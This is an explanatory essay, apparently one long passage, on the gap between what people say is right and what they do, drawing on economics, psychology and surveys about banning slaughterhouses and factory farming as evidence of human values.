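# The gap between what people say is right and what they do, as evidence of human values

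## What the gap is and what it is used to argue

The attitude-behavior gap is the difference between the share of people who endorse a moral claim and the share who act on it. Such gaps appear in diet, charitable giving and travel. Economists, psychologists and philosophers disagree on what the gaps show about human values.

A hypothetical shopper, Carol, tells a pollster that she agrees with the statement "I support a ban on slaughterhouses". That evening she buys a pack of chicken thighs, as she does most weeks. If a share *e* of the public endorses a claim and a smaller share *a* acts on it, then at least *e* − *a* of the public must, like Carol, endorse it without acting on it. The true share is higher if some of those who act do so for other reasons, such as a vegetarian who gave up meat for her heart.

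Carol need not be lying. She may believe, consistently, that a law would spare a great many animals while giving up one pack would spare none. Or she may never have connected the two events. Anyone who wants to learn her values still has to decide which of her words and deeds to go by, and that decision matters most for situations she has not yet faced.

### Three forecasts for one shopper

What would Carol buy in twenty years if she were far richer and cultivated meat (grown from animal cells without slaughter) were on the shelf next to the chicken at about the same price?

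Her stated attitude is what she says is right, or says she supports, when asked. On that basis she leaves the chicken where it is and votes to close the slaughterhouses. But she also says things that conflict with this. In *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*, Neil Dullaghan of the think tank Rethink Priorities points out that Americans who back a ban on slaughterhouses largely also agree that eating meat is a personal choice, which a ban would take away. He suggests that some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer puts to them, and some want to look good. Others may use the word "ban" to express disapproval of slaughterhouses without wanting them gone.

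A different forecast starts from the chicken thighs Carol bought. She has bought chicken for years, so she will probably keep buying it. Her revealed preference is what her choices suggest she wants, given the options and prices she faced. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. A child who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla reveals a real taste, but a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock probably does so partly because she misunderstands the risk. Carol's purchase could reflect either a real taste or a misunderstanding. She also chose from what was on the shelf that evening, at that evening's prices, and cultivated meat was not available.

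Reflective endorsement is what Carol would approve of after learning the facts, hearing the arguments and thinking them through, whereas she answers a poll in a few seconds. If she spent a month reading about how broiler chickens live and listening to people who disagree about killing animals for food, she might decide that the crowding and fear were what had troubled her, and that a hen that lives well and dies without pain isn't wronged. She would then buy a chicken from a much better farm instead of the cultivated meat or the cheap thighs. She could just as easily become a vegan or stop worrying about chickens. The main weakness of reflective endorsement as a predictor is that someone has to guess what she would conclude, because nobody has watched her go through this process.

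Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people in a far richer future would aim at the good, illustrates another weakness of reflective endorsement with the example of a birthday present. A man may suspect that after endless honest reflection he could no longer justify spending money on his partner rather than on a stranger, but he buys the present anyway. So using reflective endorsement as a forecast requires knowing both where Carol's thinking would lead and whether she would follow it.

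Carol can give these different answers without being confused. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers distinguish partial preferences, which rank options in one respect only, from total preferences, which rank them all things considered. When the pollster called, Carol was thinking almost only about the animals. In the supermarket she also had to think about dinner, the budget and two children.

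### What acting well costs

Acting well can require a person to give up money, effort, pleasure, habits or social standing. Much of the argument about the gap concerns how these sacrifices would change under abundance, a state in which technology and wealth have made most goods, including the ethical alternatives, very cheap.

Money is the easiest case. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a millionaire who can eat animal meat for a year for $10 or cultivated meat for $10.25. The difference would not affect her decision. The post adds that the robots and biology that make cultivated meat cheap would also make farmed chicken cheaper. The ethical product may therefore still cost more, but price would no longer matter to the shopper, who would buy whichever she liked better.

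Effort would probably shrink too. For Carol it means reading labels, learning new recipes and finding a dinner that the children will eat. Small efforts of this kind can block a sincere intention for years, and a numerical example from Beshears and colleagues shows how. Let an action cost 4 units of satisfaction on the day and bring 6 units a little later, and let the person count everything in the future at half its worth. Seen from a month away, both sides shrink by half:

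−(½ × 4) + (½ × 6) = +1

She resolves to do it. When the day arrives the cost counts in full, while the benefit still lies ahead:

−4 + (½ × 6) = −1

So she puts it off, and next month she resolves again. The example concerns investment in general, but it fits a plan to give up meat. It also implies that once the cost drops below 3, she acts on the day itself, although her values have not changed. If Carol's gap is of this kind, a modest fall in cost could close it.

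Whether a copy of meat would please her as much depends on what she enjoys about meat. If it is the flavor and texture, a good enough copy gives her everything she had before. But some people want meat from a real animal on a real farm, because it seems natural to them or because their parents ate it, and no copy can supply that, however cheap it is. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* gives this attachment as the main reason to doubt that people would switch. The philosopher Josh May, in *The Promise of Lab-Grown Meat*, likewise expects traditionalists on both the left and the right to resist lab-grown meat.

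Habit is harder to judge. Wealth does not remove it, and a rich person may pick up the same pack without thinking for the rest of her life. But such a habit is weak in one respect, because people often accept whatever default somebody else has set. If supermarkets and school kitchens changed what they offered first, Carol might change with them and hardly notice.

Of the things that discourage people from doing what they think is right, the risk of losing social standing seems the hardest for abundance to remove. Standing is a person's rank relative to others, so it can't be increased for everyone. If Carol's friends think that people who refuse their barbecue are prigs, she loses as much standing by refusing it at any level of income. Farmed meat could even become a mark of status once most people ordinarily eat the substitute. But social pressure could also favor the substitute, because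 in a town where most people had already switched, someone who still ate chicken might be expected to justify it.

The mix of costs differs a good deal among the three practices that supply most of the evidence on the gap.

Animals bear the harm of meat eating. Farmers and companies slaughtered more than 70 billion land animals from factory farms in 2025, according to Forethought. A meat eater who stopped would often give up less in money than in pleasure, habit and the company of other meat eaters, since dried beans already cost less than chicken.

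When people don't give to charity, the very poor lose out, most of whom the donor would never meet. Giving costs the donor money and almost nothing else. No invention can provide a cheap substitute for giving, as cultivated meat might for chicken, so only greater wealth can make giving easier.

Climate change does the most harm to future generations and to the people it already affects most. Someone who flies less gives up money, time, comfort and visits to family, knowing that her sacrifice makes almost no measurable difference. Clean, cheap energy could make most of that sacrifice unnecessary.

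### Two readings of the same behavior

Whether a future directed by humans would be good depends partly on what people do with wealth and power that nobody has had before. Nobody can observe that future yet, so people extrapolate from the present, and they disagree about what in the present best predicts it. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025), a rough research note, compares an AI system seizing control of the world with a person or small group using AI to do so. Davidson leans, with much hesitation, towards thinking the human takeover would be worse, and one of his premises is that humans do not come close to living up to their own moral standards. He also gives a counterargument, that many bad people do harm as a means to something else, and a ruler who already has everything has less reason to mistreat anyone.

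That last thought is central to the hopeful reading, on which people hold good values but often don't act on them because doing so is expensive or inconvenient. Carol buys chicken because she wants dinner, and she would rather the bird had not suffered. Her concern for the bird may be weak, and today taste, convenience and price outweigh it. If an alternative matched chicken on all three, even a weak concern would be enough to settle her choice. She would need no new values, only the ones she expressed to the pollster. The same reasoning applies to farming itself. Farms treat animals badly mainly because good treatment costs money, and a rich enough society could easily afford it. Much the same is true of giving, since extra wealth adds less and less to a rich person's own comfort and leaves her more to spare for others. Those who take this view treat what people do now as evidence about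 scarcity, and they add that choices made in a hurry, from habit and with poor information are bad evidence of what anyone values.

On the skeptical reading, choices show people's real values, because stating a value requires no sacrifice. Carol gives up nothing by agreeing with a pollster, and agreeing makes her feel like a kind person, so she would probably agree whether she cared a great deal about chickens or hardly at all. What she is willing to give up for them is a better measure, and so far she has given up nothing. Scarcity doesn't excuse her either. Lewis Bollard, who writes a newsletter on farm animal welfare, observes in *What could AI mean for animals?* that the world is already rich enough to end factory farming many times over and chooses not to. A skeptic can add that people fail to make many improvements for animals that would cost almost nothing, which is hard to explain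 if cost is the obstacle. Even great wealth may not remove the need to choose, because it brings new things to want. Forethought mentions people who might wish to own more galaxies for their own sake, or to have grander works of art than a rival. Someone with such wants would always have another use for resources, and would keep putting it ahead of a weak concern for animals.

The two readings reflect an older dispute about whether choices deserve this authority. The economist Tyler Cowen argues in his book *Stubborn Attachments* that people are too often confused, inconsistent or badly informed for "what we want" to define the good. Robin Hanson replies in *Moral Choices Reveal Preferences* that if a person's moral choices are reasonably consistent, the preferences behind them describe exactly what she takes the good to be, and she has no other standard. Hanson allows for mistakes and has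 moral choices in mind, so a trip to the supermarket may not count for much on his view. But his argument means the optimist has to explain where Carol's better values are if they appear in none of her choices.

If Carol switched to cultivated meat, that would not by itself show that she cared more about chickens. She might buy it because it was cheaper or because it did not carry salmonella, and so do the right thing while her concern for chickens stayed as weak as before. Bramble (2017), in *Lab-grown meat could let humanity ignore a serious moral failing*, thinks this is the most likely way for factory farming to end. He would still welcome it for the animals' sake, but he worries that the indifference that let people tolerate the farms would remain when some other group needed help and no cheap substitute was on sale. He thinks the same of clean energy, which could halt climate change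 without making people care more about future generations. Predicting what Carol will buy is therefore different from judging her values, and anyone who wants to know how she would treat the next group needs to do both.

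## How values can be inferred from words and actions

Economists have mostly inferred what people value from their choices, while psychologists have more often asked them. Some psychologists now treat answers and choices as two signs of the same attitude. Both approaches need an assumption about how a person gets from valuing something to acting on it. What we can infer about Carol's values from her chicken thighs depends on that assumption.

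### Preferences read from purchases

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed what became revealed preference theory. Earlier economists had explained choices by utility, a satisfaction that nobody could observe. Samuelson wanted to do without it, so he started from purchases. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the basket she bought. To be consistent, she must not later buy the rejected basket while she can still afford the preferred one.

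Suppose Carol has $12 to spend, and a pack of chicken and a block of tofu cost $4 each. She buys two packs and one block. One pack and two blocks would have cost the same, so she has revealed a preference for the basket with more chicken. A week later chicken costs $5 and tofu $3, and she buys one pack and two blocks for $11. This is consistent with her first purchase, because that basket would now cost $13. But suppose chicken then falls to $3 and tofu rises to $5, and she again buys one pack and two blocks. She spends $13, when two packs and one block would have cost $11. No fixed ranking of baskets fits both this purchase and her first. If her purchases contain no such conflict, either directly or through a chain of other baskets, an economist can construct a ranking that fits them all.

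When chicken cost $5, Carol bought less of it, though her preferences had not changed. So revealed preference theory supports the skeptical reading of the gap less than it seems to. An economist who uses the theory properly does not assume that people will keep buying the same things when prices change. The ranking also leaves out Carol's reasons. She may not care about chickens at all, or she may care enough to pay an extra 50 cents but not the extra dollar that the alternative costs.

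### What Sen thought a choice contains

In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1973) rejected the idea that a theory of choice could ignore what lies behind people's choices. He argued that economists care about revealed preferences only because they assume that choices reveal something beyond the choices themselves. Without that assumption, "Carol prefers chicken" would mean only that she bought chicken.

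He used the prisoner's dilemma to show how the assumption can fail. Two suspects sit in separate cells. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. If each wants only the shortest sentence for himself but follows a rule against informing on a partner, both stay silent. An observer who inferred their preferences from their choices would wrongly conclude that each man cared about the other's sentence.

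In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. A woman who avoids meat because the thought of slaughter makes her ill is acting from sympathy, and she feels better for it. If the thought doesn't trouble her, but she believes slaughter is wrong and gives up a dinner she would have enjoyed, she is acting from commitment, and her choice no longer shows what is best for her. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) recounts that Sen was arguing against the old economic principle that self-interest alone moves people. He thought a choice could be a compromise among many considerations, with the chooser's own welfare as only one of them.

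Amartya Sen complained, in a passage quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), that economists give a person a single preference ordering and expect it to represent her interests, her welfare, her idea of what she should do and her actual choices. He wrote that someone who had no use for the distinctions between these things "must be a bit of a fool".

An economist can treat commitments as preferences. If Carol gives up chicken out of duty, then she prefers doing her duty to eating chicken, and a ranking that includes duty will predict her purchases well. But the ranking doesn't show whether duty or pleasure led her to buy something, which matters because a change in circumstances may affect only one of them.

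Carol's purchase of the thighs reflects her enjoyment of chicken, her commitment to giving the children a dinner they will eat, her budget, the shop's stock, and her beliefs. If she believes the birds lived outdoors because the pack shows a meadow, her purchase is little evidence that she accepts crowded sheds.

Sen also suggested that people can have preferences about their own preferences. Carol might like chicken more than lentils and still wish she had a vegetarian's tastes. She shops according to the tastes she has, so her purchases may not reveal the wish. The simplest way to find out about it is to ask her.

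### When choices are poor evidence of interests

Beshears and colleagues use choices as evidence of a person's normative preferences, meaning their actual interests. But they say economists should trust choices less under five conditions: when people accept a default, face a complicated decision, have little experience of the results, are the target of marketing, or have to weigh benefits and drawbacks that come at different times.

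A clear example of how defaults affect choices comes from four companies that changed how employees joined a retirement savings plan. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% were members six months after being hired. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them leave, between 86% and 96% were members. An economist who saw only one of these arrangements could easily have drawn a confident conclusion about how much the workers wanted to save, but would have reached the opposite conclusion from the other.

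Experience can correct mistakes. People with new credit card accounts pay four times as much in fees as people whose accounts are at least four years old, and each time they pay a particular fee, their chance of paying it again the next month falls by a third. Beshears and colleagues therefore recommend giving more weight to the choices of experienced people. By that rule, Carol's long history of buying chicken should count for a lot.

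But cardholders learn from late fees because they pay them, while the harm of chicken farming falls on the chickens rather than the buyer. Years of buying chicken thighs have taught Carol how she likes them cooked, but nothing about how the chickens are raised. Similarly, someone who never gives to charity gets no reminder of the people she might have helped. Long experience makes Carol's purchases good evidence of her tastes, but not much better evidence of her moral views.

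Looking at millions of shoppers instead of one does not necessarily help, because errors cancel out in an average only if they point in different directions. If most people underestimate how badly chickens live, average purchases will reflect that mistake.

Beshears and colleagues give some weight to what people say about their preferences, which economists have traditionally dismissed, but they don't take it at face value. About 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the previous year before starting again. Trying to quit is unpleasant, so many of these smokers probably meant what they said. Statements by workers at one company are harder to interpret. Two-thirds said they saved too little, and a third of those planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. Their statements predicted their behavior poorly, though the workers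 may still have been honest about what they thought was good for them.

Beshears and colleagues want models of decision-making that can explain both what people say and what they do. They also think it is useful to ask people how confident they are in a choice. Investors who picked index funds with low fees were more confident than those who picked nearly identical funds with high fees. If Carol had similar doubts when she bought her chicken, that would be a reason to give the purchase less weight as evidence of what she values.

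### One attitude, different difficulties

The Campbell paradigm in psychology explains words and deeds in the same way. Donald Campbell proposed the idea in 1963, and Florian Kaiser, Katarzyna Byrka and Terry Hartig revived it in 2010. Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, treat saying and doing as two kinds of behavior that express the same attitude at different levels of difficulty. Difficulty includes the money, time, effort and any other sacrifice a behavior requires. Ticking a box in favor of protecting the environment is easy, recycling paper takes some effort, and living without a car takes much more.

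On this account, a gap between words and deeds is unsurprising because acting on an attitude is usually harder than stating it, just as integration is harder than addition and fewer students can do it. The amount of difficulty a person will overcome for an attitude shows how strong it is.

Campbell's own version was strict: anyone who does a hard thing must also do every easier one. Real people are less orderly, so Kaiser and his colleagues replaced it with the Rasch model, which gives only the probability of each behavior:

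ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = attitude − difficulty

Here *p* is the probability that a person performs the behavior, and *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds that she does. If her attitude equals the behavior's difficulty, the odds are even. Each extra point of attitude multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and each extra point of difficulty divides them by the same amount.

Suppose everyone in a town has an attitude of 0 towards sparing farm animals. Agreeing with a statement against slaughterhouses has a difficulty of −2. Attitude minus difficulty is 0 − (−2) = 2, so the odds of agreeing are about 7.4 to 1, and 88% of the town agrees. Buying a substitute for chicken has a difficulty of +2, so attitude minus difficulty is −2, and only 12% buy it. If better taste, lower prices and easier recipes then cut the difficulty of buying it to −2, purchases rise to 88%, even though everyone's attitude towards sparing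 farm animals is still 0.

In a real town attitudes would vary, so the same cut in difficulty would affect people's behavior differently, even though it would multiply everyone's odds of buying the substitute by about 55. Someone with an attitude of −2 would go from a 2% chance of buying it to 50%, and someone with an attitude of +2 would go from 50% to 98%.

Critics, including Campbell himself, worried that inferring attitudes from behavior could be circular. If a psychologist infers that Carol cares little about animals because she buys chicken, he can't then use that attitude to explain why she buys it. Kaiser and Wilson answer that a researcher can measure the attitude from some behaviors and use it to predict others. They tested this on a survey of 2,257 Americans from the 1984 presidential election, combining 44 opinions and feelings about Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale into one score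 and using it to predict how people later said they had voted. The chance of classifying a voter correctly rose from 58% to 87%.

That is a strong result, but voting for Reagan is also fairly easy and demands little more of a person than praising him to an interviewer. The test is therefore more relevant to whether Carol would vote to close slaughterhouses than to what she would buy for dinner. Kaiser and Wilson also acknowledge that they had no prediction of which survey items would be harder to endorse, although the paradigm normally requires one.

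A weak correlation between an attitude and a behavior can mislead too. For example, one woman cycles to work to protect the climate, and her neighbor cycles for exercise. A third woman cares about the climate as much as the first but drives because she has a bad knee. Concern for the climate predicts cycling poorly among the three, even though it is why the first woman cycles. Kaiser and Brüggemann (2025) make this argument about the attitude-behavior gap in general in *Uncovering the relevance of reasons for behavior*. They reanalyzed two sets of data and found evidence that environmental protection was a real reason for particular decisions to act or not to act.

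### The same numbers from weak concern

The town's figures, 88% agreeing and 12% buying, have another possible explanation. Researchers who use the Rasch model estimate a behavior's difficulty from how few people do it, so the model will rate a rare purchase as difficult. Attitudes also can't be checked against a physical standard, the way a thermometer can be checked against freezing water. Kaiser and Wilson (2025) argue in *Explaining behavior with mental attributes* that, for this reason, psychologists must validate their measurements far more thoroughly before treating attitudes as causes.

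Suppose, then, that people in the town agree with the statement because they wish to look good. Their answers are no guide to how much they care about animals. Their real concern is weak, at −2, and buying the substitute already has a difficulty of 0. The scale has no natural zero, so this rival model can use 0 to mean that nothing stands in the way:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −2 − 0 = −2

Again 12% buy the substitute. But now no cost remains to remove, so purchases stay at 12%.

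The two models fit today's figures equally well but make completely different predictions about abundance. More survey questions would not show which model is right. If fewer people sign a petition than tick a box, and fewer still give money, the Campbell paradigm holds that the decline occurs because each act is harder than the last. But people who only want to look good would also choose the easiest way to do so. An anonymous poll might show how many people had agreed to look good, but it would not show why so few buy the substitute.

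Only varying how difficult it is to buy a meat substitute can distinguish the models, as when a shop lowers the substitute's price to that of meat. A rise in purchases towards 88% would favor the Campbell account, while no change would favor the rival. The truth could also lie between the two. For example, on the rival's scale, a concern of −1 and a difficulty of 1 would produce purchases of 12% today and 27% once the difficulty was removed.

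If lowering the price of a substitute does not increase purchases, that does not by itself prove that people's concern is weak, because taste or habit may still be stopping them from buying it. A rise in purchases can also mislead, because some people will buy the substitute only to save money.

### Separating values from errors

Even a perfect record of Carol's choices at every price would not fully reveal her values. Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this claim in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They were writing about machines that try to learn what people want by watching them, but the argument applies to any observer.

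One model divides a person into two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to how much she values it. The planner is everything that turns those values into behavior, including her intelligence, habits and mistakes. Together they produce her policy, which is what she does in every situation. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both parts from it.

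Inferring a person's values from their behavior is like being told that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to name them. They could be 3 and 4, 2 and 6, or −3 and −4. Likewise, for any policy (how the person acts) and any reward function (what they value), there is some planner (a way of turning values into actions) that produces that policy from that reward function. This is true because one possible planner produces the same policy whatever the person values.

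Carol may value chicken dinners and shop sensibly for them. She may value nothing and act by reflex. Or she may have the opposite of the values in the first account and always choose the worst available action by her own standards. All three accounts predict the same purchases. More observation cannot tell them apart, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows how she would act in every situation.

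Some absurd explanations still do very well if we apply the obvious remedy, Occam's razor, and prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation. Once a program contains Carol's policy, it needs only a few more instructions to add that she values exactly what she does. Reversing both her values and her planner also takes little more than two minus signs.

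A realistic account would be much longer because it would have to describe each bias and its size. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The simplicity rule would therefore tend to favor the absurd accounts over the realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the result about absurd explanations only for programming languages that meet a condition they consider reasonable. Their claim that every realistic account is longer is a conjecture, which they support with informal arguments.

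Someone trying to help a person could harm her by mistaking her values. If the helper assumes nothing about how rational she is, then for any action the helper takes, some set of values fits her behavior and makes the result at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

The observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as a mistake. People make such assumptions about one another all the time and often agree. Almost anyone would say that Carol buys chicken because she wants dinner, and would reject the idea that she is devoted to protecting chickens but fails every week. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, will be sufficient to infer people's values.

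The result is evidence against the claim that values can be read directly from behavior. The skeptic who infers Carol's values from her shopping assumes that she makes few important mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this as a workable approximation in many cases, but point out that a person who fails to reach an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail. The optimist also has to defend an assumption, that Carol's habits and inattention obstruct her values rather than express them. Carol's own testimony can help, but answering a question is also behavior, and interpreting her answer requires assuming that she understood the question and tried to answer truthfully.

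This difficulty affects inferences about Carol's values more than predictions of her behavior. The price test could still show how many people in her town would buy the substitute. But to conclude from those purchases that the buyers had cared about animals all along, an observer would also have to assume that people usually act on their concerns when doing so is easy.

### Five explanations of a gap

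The two explanations in the worked example are high cost and overstated answers. Hot or Cool, a sustainability think tank, gives both for the attitude-behavior gap. It says that some survey respondents may exaggerate their environmental concern because such concern has become fashionable, while others sincerely intend to act but overlook the constraints they will face.

Collective action supplies another explanation: like Carol, people may see a point in a law but none in acting alone.

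In motivated avoidance, people protect a comfortable choice by not learning about its effects or by finding excuses for it. The preprint *Why pro-environmental attitudes don't always translate in behavior* links such excuses to obstacles that make it harder to act well. In its model, these obstacles create a conflict between attitude and behavior, and people may respond by disengaging from their moral standards. If so, removing the obstacles should remove much of the need for excuses, although people may keep the excuses they already have.

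People show weakness of will when they keep putting off good intentions. *Willpower is linked to eco-friendly habits* (Petrova, 2026) reports research in which people with strong willpower had more consistent eco-friendly habits, but short-term changes in self-discipline did not directly alter what they did. The findings support making the better choice easy over urging people to try harder.

Several of these explanations can be true of the same person. The predictions below assume that every important cost falls, not only the price.

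| Explanation | Why words and deeds differ | What should happen once costs fall |
|---|---|---|
| High cost | People care, but acting on it requires them to give up too much. | Action rises as costs fall and approaches the share of people who endorse the claim. |
| Overstated answers | People claim more concern than they have. | Action changes little, except among people who switch for other reasons, such as saving money. |
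| Collective action | People would accept a shared sacrifice but see little point in making it alone. | Individual action may stay low until the cost is almost nil. A binding rule could win support sooner. |
| Motivated avoidance | People avoid facts that would make a comfortable choice harder to justify. | People have less reason to look away, so action rises, perhaps after a delay while old excuses persist. |
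| Weakness of will | People intend to act but put it off when the immediate cost arrives. | Action rises sharply once the immediate cost is small enough, especially if the better choice becomes the default. |

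## What polls on slaughterhouses and factory farming measure

The statement Carol agreed with, "I support a ban on slaughterhouses", comes from a real survey. In October 2017 the Sentience Institute, which studies public attitudes for animal advocates, put it to a sample of American adults, and 47% of those with an opinion agreed. Very few Americans are vegetarians, so the result seems to show a huge gap between what people say about meat and what they eat. Several researchers doubted the result, asked the question in other ways, and got very different answers.

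### The 2017 survey

The polling company Ipsos recruited 1,094 people whose age, sex, region, ethnicity and income roughly matched the country's. Participants rated each statement from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", or chose "no opinion". Anthis (2017) reported in *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017* that 49% supported a ban on factory farming and 33% supported a ban on all animal farming, with a margin of error of 3.6 percentage points. The answers surprised him too. Before the survey, he had registered a range for each result that he was 80% confident would contain it, and his range for the slaughterhouse ban was 15% to 42%.

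These percentages leave out people who had no opinion. When Rethink Priorities included them, 43% of respondents supported banning slaughterhouses, 42% supported banning factory farming and 30% supported banning animal farming. None of the bans had majority support, with or without the undecided. Leaving out the undecided makes sense for predicting a referendum if they wouldn't vote, but it exaggerates how many people hold a given view.

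The most popular statement in the survey was that eating meat is a personal choice and nobody has the right to tell the respondent what to do. Of those with an opinion, 97.5% agreed, including most supporters of a ban. Animal Charity Evaluators thought this result and the support for a factory farming ban deserved more discussion than Anthis gave them.

The two answers conflict less than they seem, because the statement combines two claims. Someone who dislikes being lectured by vegetarians could agree with it for that reason and still accept a law that applied to everybody. And if some people agree with almost any statement, this inflates both the 97.5% and the 47%.

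Respondents' beliefs about farms explain more. In the same survey, 58% agreed that most farmed animals are treated well, and 75% said that they usually bought products from animals treated humanely. Yet nearly all livestock in the United States lives in industrial facilities, according to Sentient Media's *More Than 71% of Americans Oppose Common Factory Farming Practices*. Since 49% wanted to ban factory farming and 75% believed that their own purchases were usually humane, at least about a quarter of respondents must have held both views. Carol may be one of them, and may expect a ban to close other people's suppliers but not her own.

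Anthis also asked about plant-based foods that closely resembled meat, dairy and eggs and cost the same. Of the respondents, 63% thought people should eat more of these foods, and 56% said they would prefer to do so themselves. For cultivated meat, the figures were 56% and 53%. These questions come closest to the conditions of abundance, but respondents were predicting their own behavior without having to buy anything.

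### Repeating the question

The Sentience Institute ran the survey again in 2019, 2020, 2021, 2023 and 2025. *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017–2025* (Anthis and Ladak, 2026) contains the answers of all 7,165 participants.

Attitudes changed little between 2017 and 2021. Ladak and Anthis (2021), in *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey*, found that opposition to animal farming rose in 2019 but by 2020 did not differ significantly from its 2017 level. Fewer people than in 2017 called factory farming one of the most important social issues. Among those with an opinion, support for banning slaughterhouses was 45% in 2020 and 49% in 2021. Ladak and Anthis (2022), in *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey*, found that 75% felt some discomfort with the animal farming industry in 2021, compared with 70% in 2017.

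So the 47% result was not due to chance in one sample. But Neil Dullaghan of Rethink Priorities points out that repeating a procedure can't show that it measures the right thing. A researcher who used hair length to measure intelligence would wrongly find, every time, that women were more intelligent than men. Dullaghan suspects respondents of habits such as agreeing with any statement and using "ban" to express disapproval, which could produce the same misleading answer in repeated surveys.

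Psychologists call the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content acquiescence, or agreement bias. In the 2017 poll, every statement about a ban began with "I support". Anthis used few reversed statements because he feared they would confuse people, and he admitted that this might have been a mistake. The series has since included the reversed statement "I oppose a ban on slaughterhouses", according to Our World in Data's *Bans on factory farming and slaughterhouses* (2026).

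A reversed statement makes it possible to estimate the bias. Suppose a share *c* of respondents agrees with anything, and a share *t* of the rest truly wants the ban. Then:

agree with "I support a ban" = *c* + (1 − *c*)*t*

agree with "I oppose a ban" = *c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *t*)

The two figures add up to 1 + *c*, so any excess over 100% is the share that agrees with anything. If 47% agreed with the first statement and 65% with the second, the total would be 112%, so 12% of respondents would agree with anything. True support among the others would be (47 − 12) / 88, or about 40%. If the total were 100%, agreement bias could not explain the 47%.

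This method would not catch social desirability bias, the habit of answering to make a good impression, because people who do this would reject the reversed statement. Anthis tried to limit the bias by leaving the Sentience Institute's name and any mention of advocacy out of the survey. Some probably remained, since respondents said they would give an average of $5.97 out of an imaginary $10 to a group that helps farmed animals, which is generous even for a hypothetical gift.

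In expressive answering, a person uses a question to voice a feeling, much as a fan might shout that the referee should be locked up without wanting him arrested. The 2017 answers hint at this. Closing every slaughterhouse would end almost all meat production, so a respondent thinking about the consequences should find it nearly as drastic as a ban on animal farming, which 33% supported. Yet support for closing slaughterhouses was almost the same as support for banning factory farming. Eggs and milk may explain some of the gap between closing slaughterhouses and banning animal farming, since only the farming ban would end their production too. But many respondents probably took "slaughterhouse" to mean a place where people treat animals badly, and said they were against it.

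### Spelling out what a ban would do

F. Bailey Norwood of Oklahoma State University and his colleague Susan Murray wrote that the 2017 results "frankly, seemed outrageous". They repeated the survey and got about the same answers. They then asked supporters of a ban on slaughterhouses whether they had known that slaughterhouses turn livestock into meat and that without them there would be no meat to eat, and 27.1% said no.

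Illinois Extension (2018) reports what Norwood and Murray did next. They counted those people as opponents, which cut support to about 34%:

47% × (1 − 0.271) ≈ 34%

This correction could be too small. As Dullaghan notes, it is embarrassing to admit to having just agreed to something without understanding it, so some people who had not understood probably said they had. The correction could also be too large, because it assumes that everyone who misunderstood the ban would have opposed it if they had understood it. Some might have supported it anyway.

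Norwood and Murray thought 34% was still too high and suspected that the order of the questions had inflated it. Before the questions about bans, respondents had considered whether they were uncomfortable with the food industry's use of animals. Norwood and Murray expected that the answers would have been different if the survey had opened with statements such as "Meat is a healthy food".

Norwood and another economist, Britton, later tested this idea in *Can Identity Theory Improve Survey Design?* (2022). They reasoned that questions about animal pain remind people of the person they would like to be, and that after answering as that person, people might not want to sound like an ordinary meat eater. In 2019, they showed 2,354 Americans three statements about animal pain and the three statements about bans from the 2017 survey, randomizing which set came first.

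Question order had little effect on the answers. Britton and Norwood scored each respondent by how many idealistic questions she had recently answered. A typical increase in that score raised agreement with the bans by about 0.06 points on a seven-point scale. The largest possible difference in score would have changed an answer by an estimated less than a third of a point. The experiment therefore gave little support to the explanation Norwood had favored.

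Britton and Norwood also found no significant agreement bias when they showed some people "I always vote" and others "Sometimes I fail to vote". But people know whether they vote, and they may be more willing to agree with a statement about slaughterhouses, which most of them have rarely thought about.

Agreement with the bans fell significantly when the statements spelled out the consequences. About half the respondents saw a longer version of the slaughterhouse statement, "I support a ban on slaughterhouses and will stop eating meat". The statements about the other two bans also had longer versions, and the one on factory farming mentioned higher food prices. In Dullaghan's quick count of part of the data, which Norwood could not confirm, 26% agreed with the short statement about slaughterhouses and 18% with the long one, while disagreement rose from 37% to 58%.

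Most of the drop from 43% in 2017 to 26% probably comes from the answer scale. Britton and Norwood let people answer "neither agree nor disagree", and 37% of those who saw the short statement chose this option or an equivalent. Among those who took a side, 42% supported the ban, not far below the 47% that Anthis found.

The longer statement explains the ban's effect but also adds a promise about the respondent's own diet, which a sincere supporter of the ban might refuse to make. Carol could be such a supporter, since she may see a point in a law but none in acting alone. Some of the fall in agreement must come from this reluctance rather than from learning that a ban would end meat.

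### Hearing both sides

Rethink Priorities changed the question more thoroughly. In July 2022 it asked 700 Americans whether they supported or opposed a proposal in Congress to make slaughterhouses illegal. The question explained what slaughterhouses are and gave arguments for and against the ban. The arguments for it were that killing animals is wrong and that no way of killing them for meat is humane. The arguments against it were that people have a right to eat meat, that existing practices are humane and keep meat affordable, and that the country could prevent inhumane killing without a ban.

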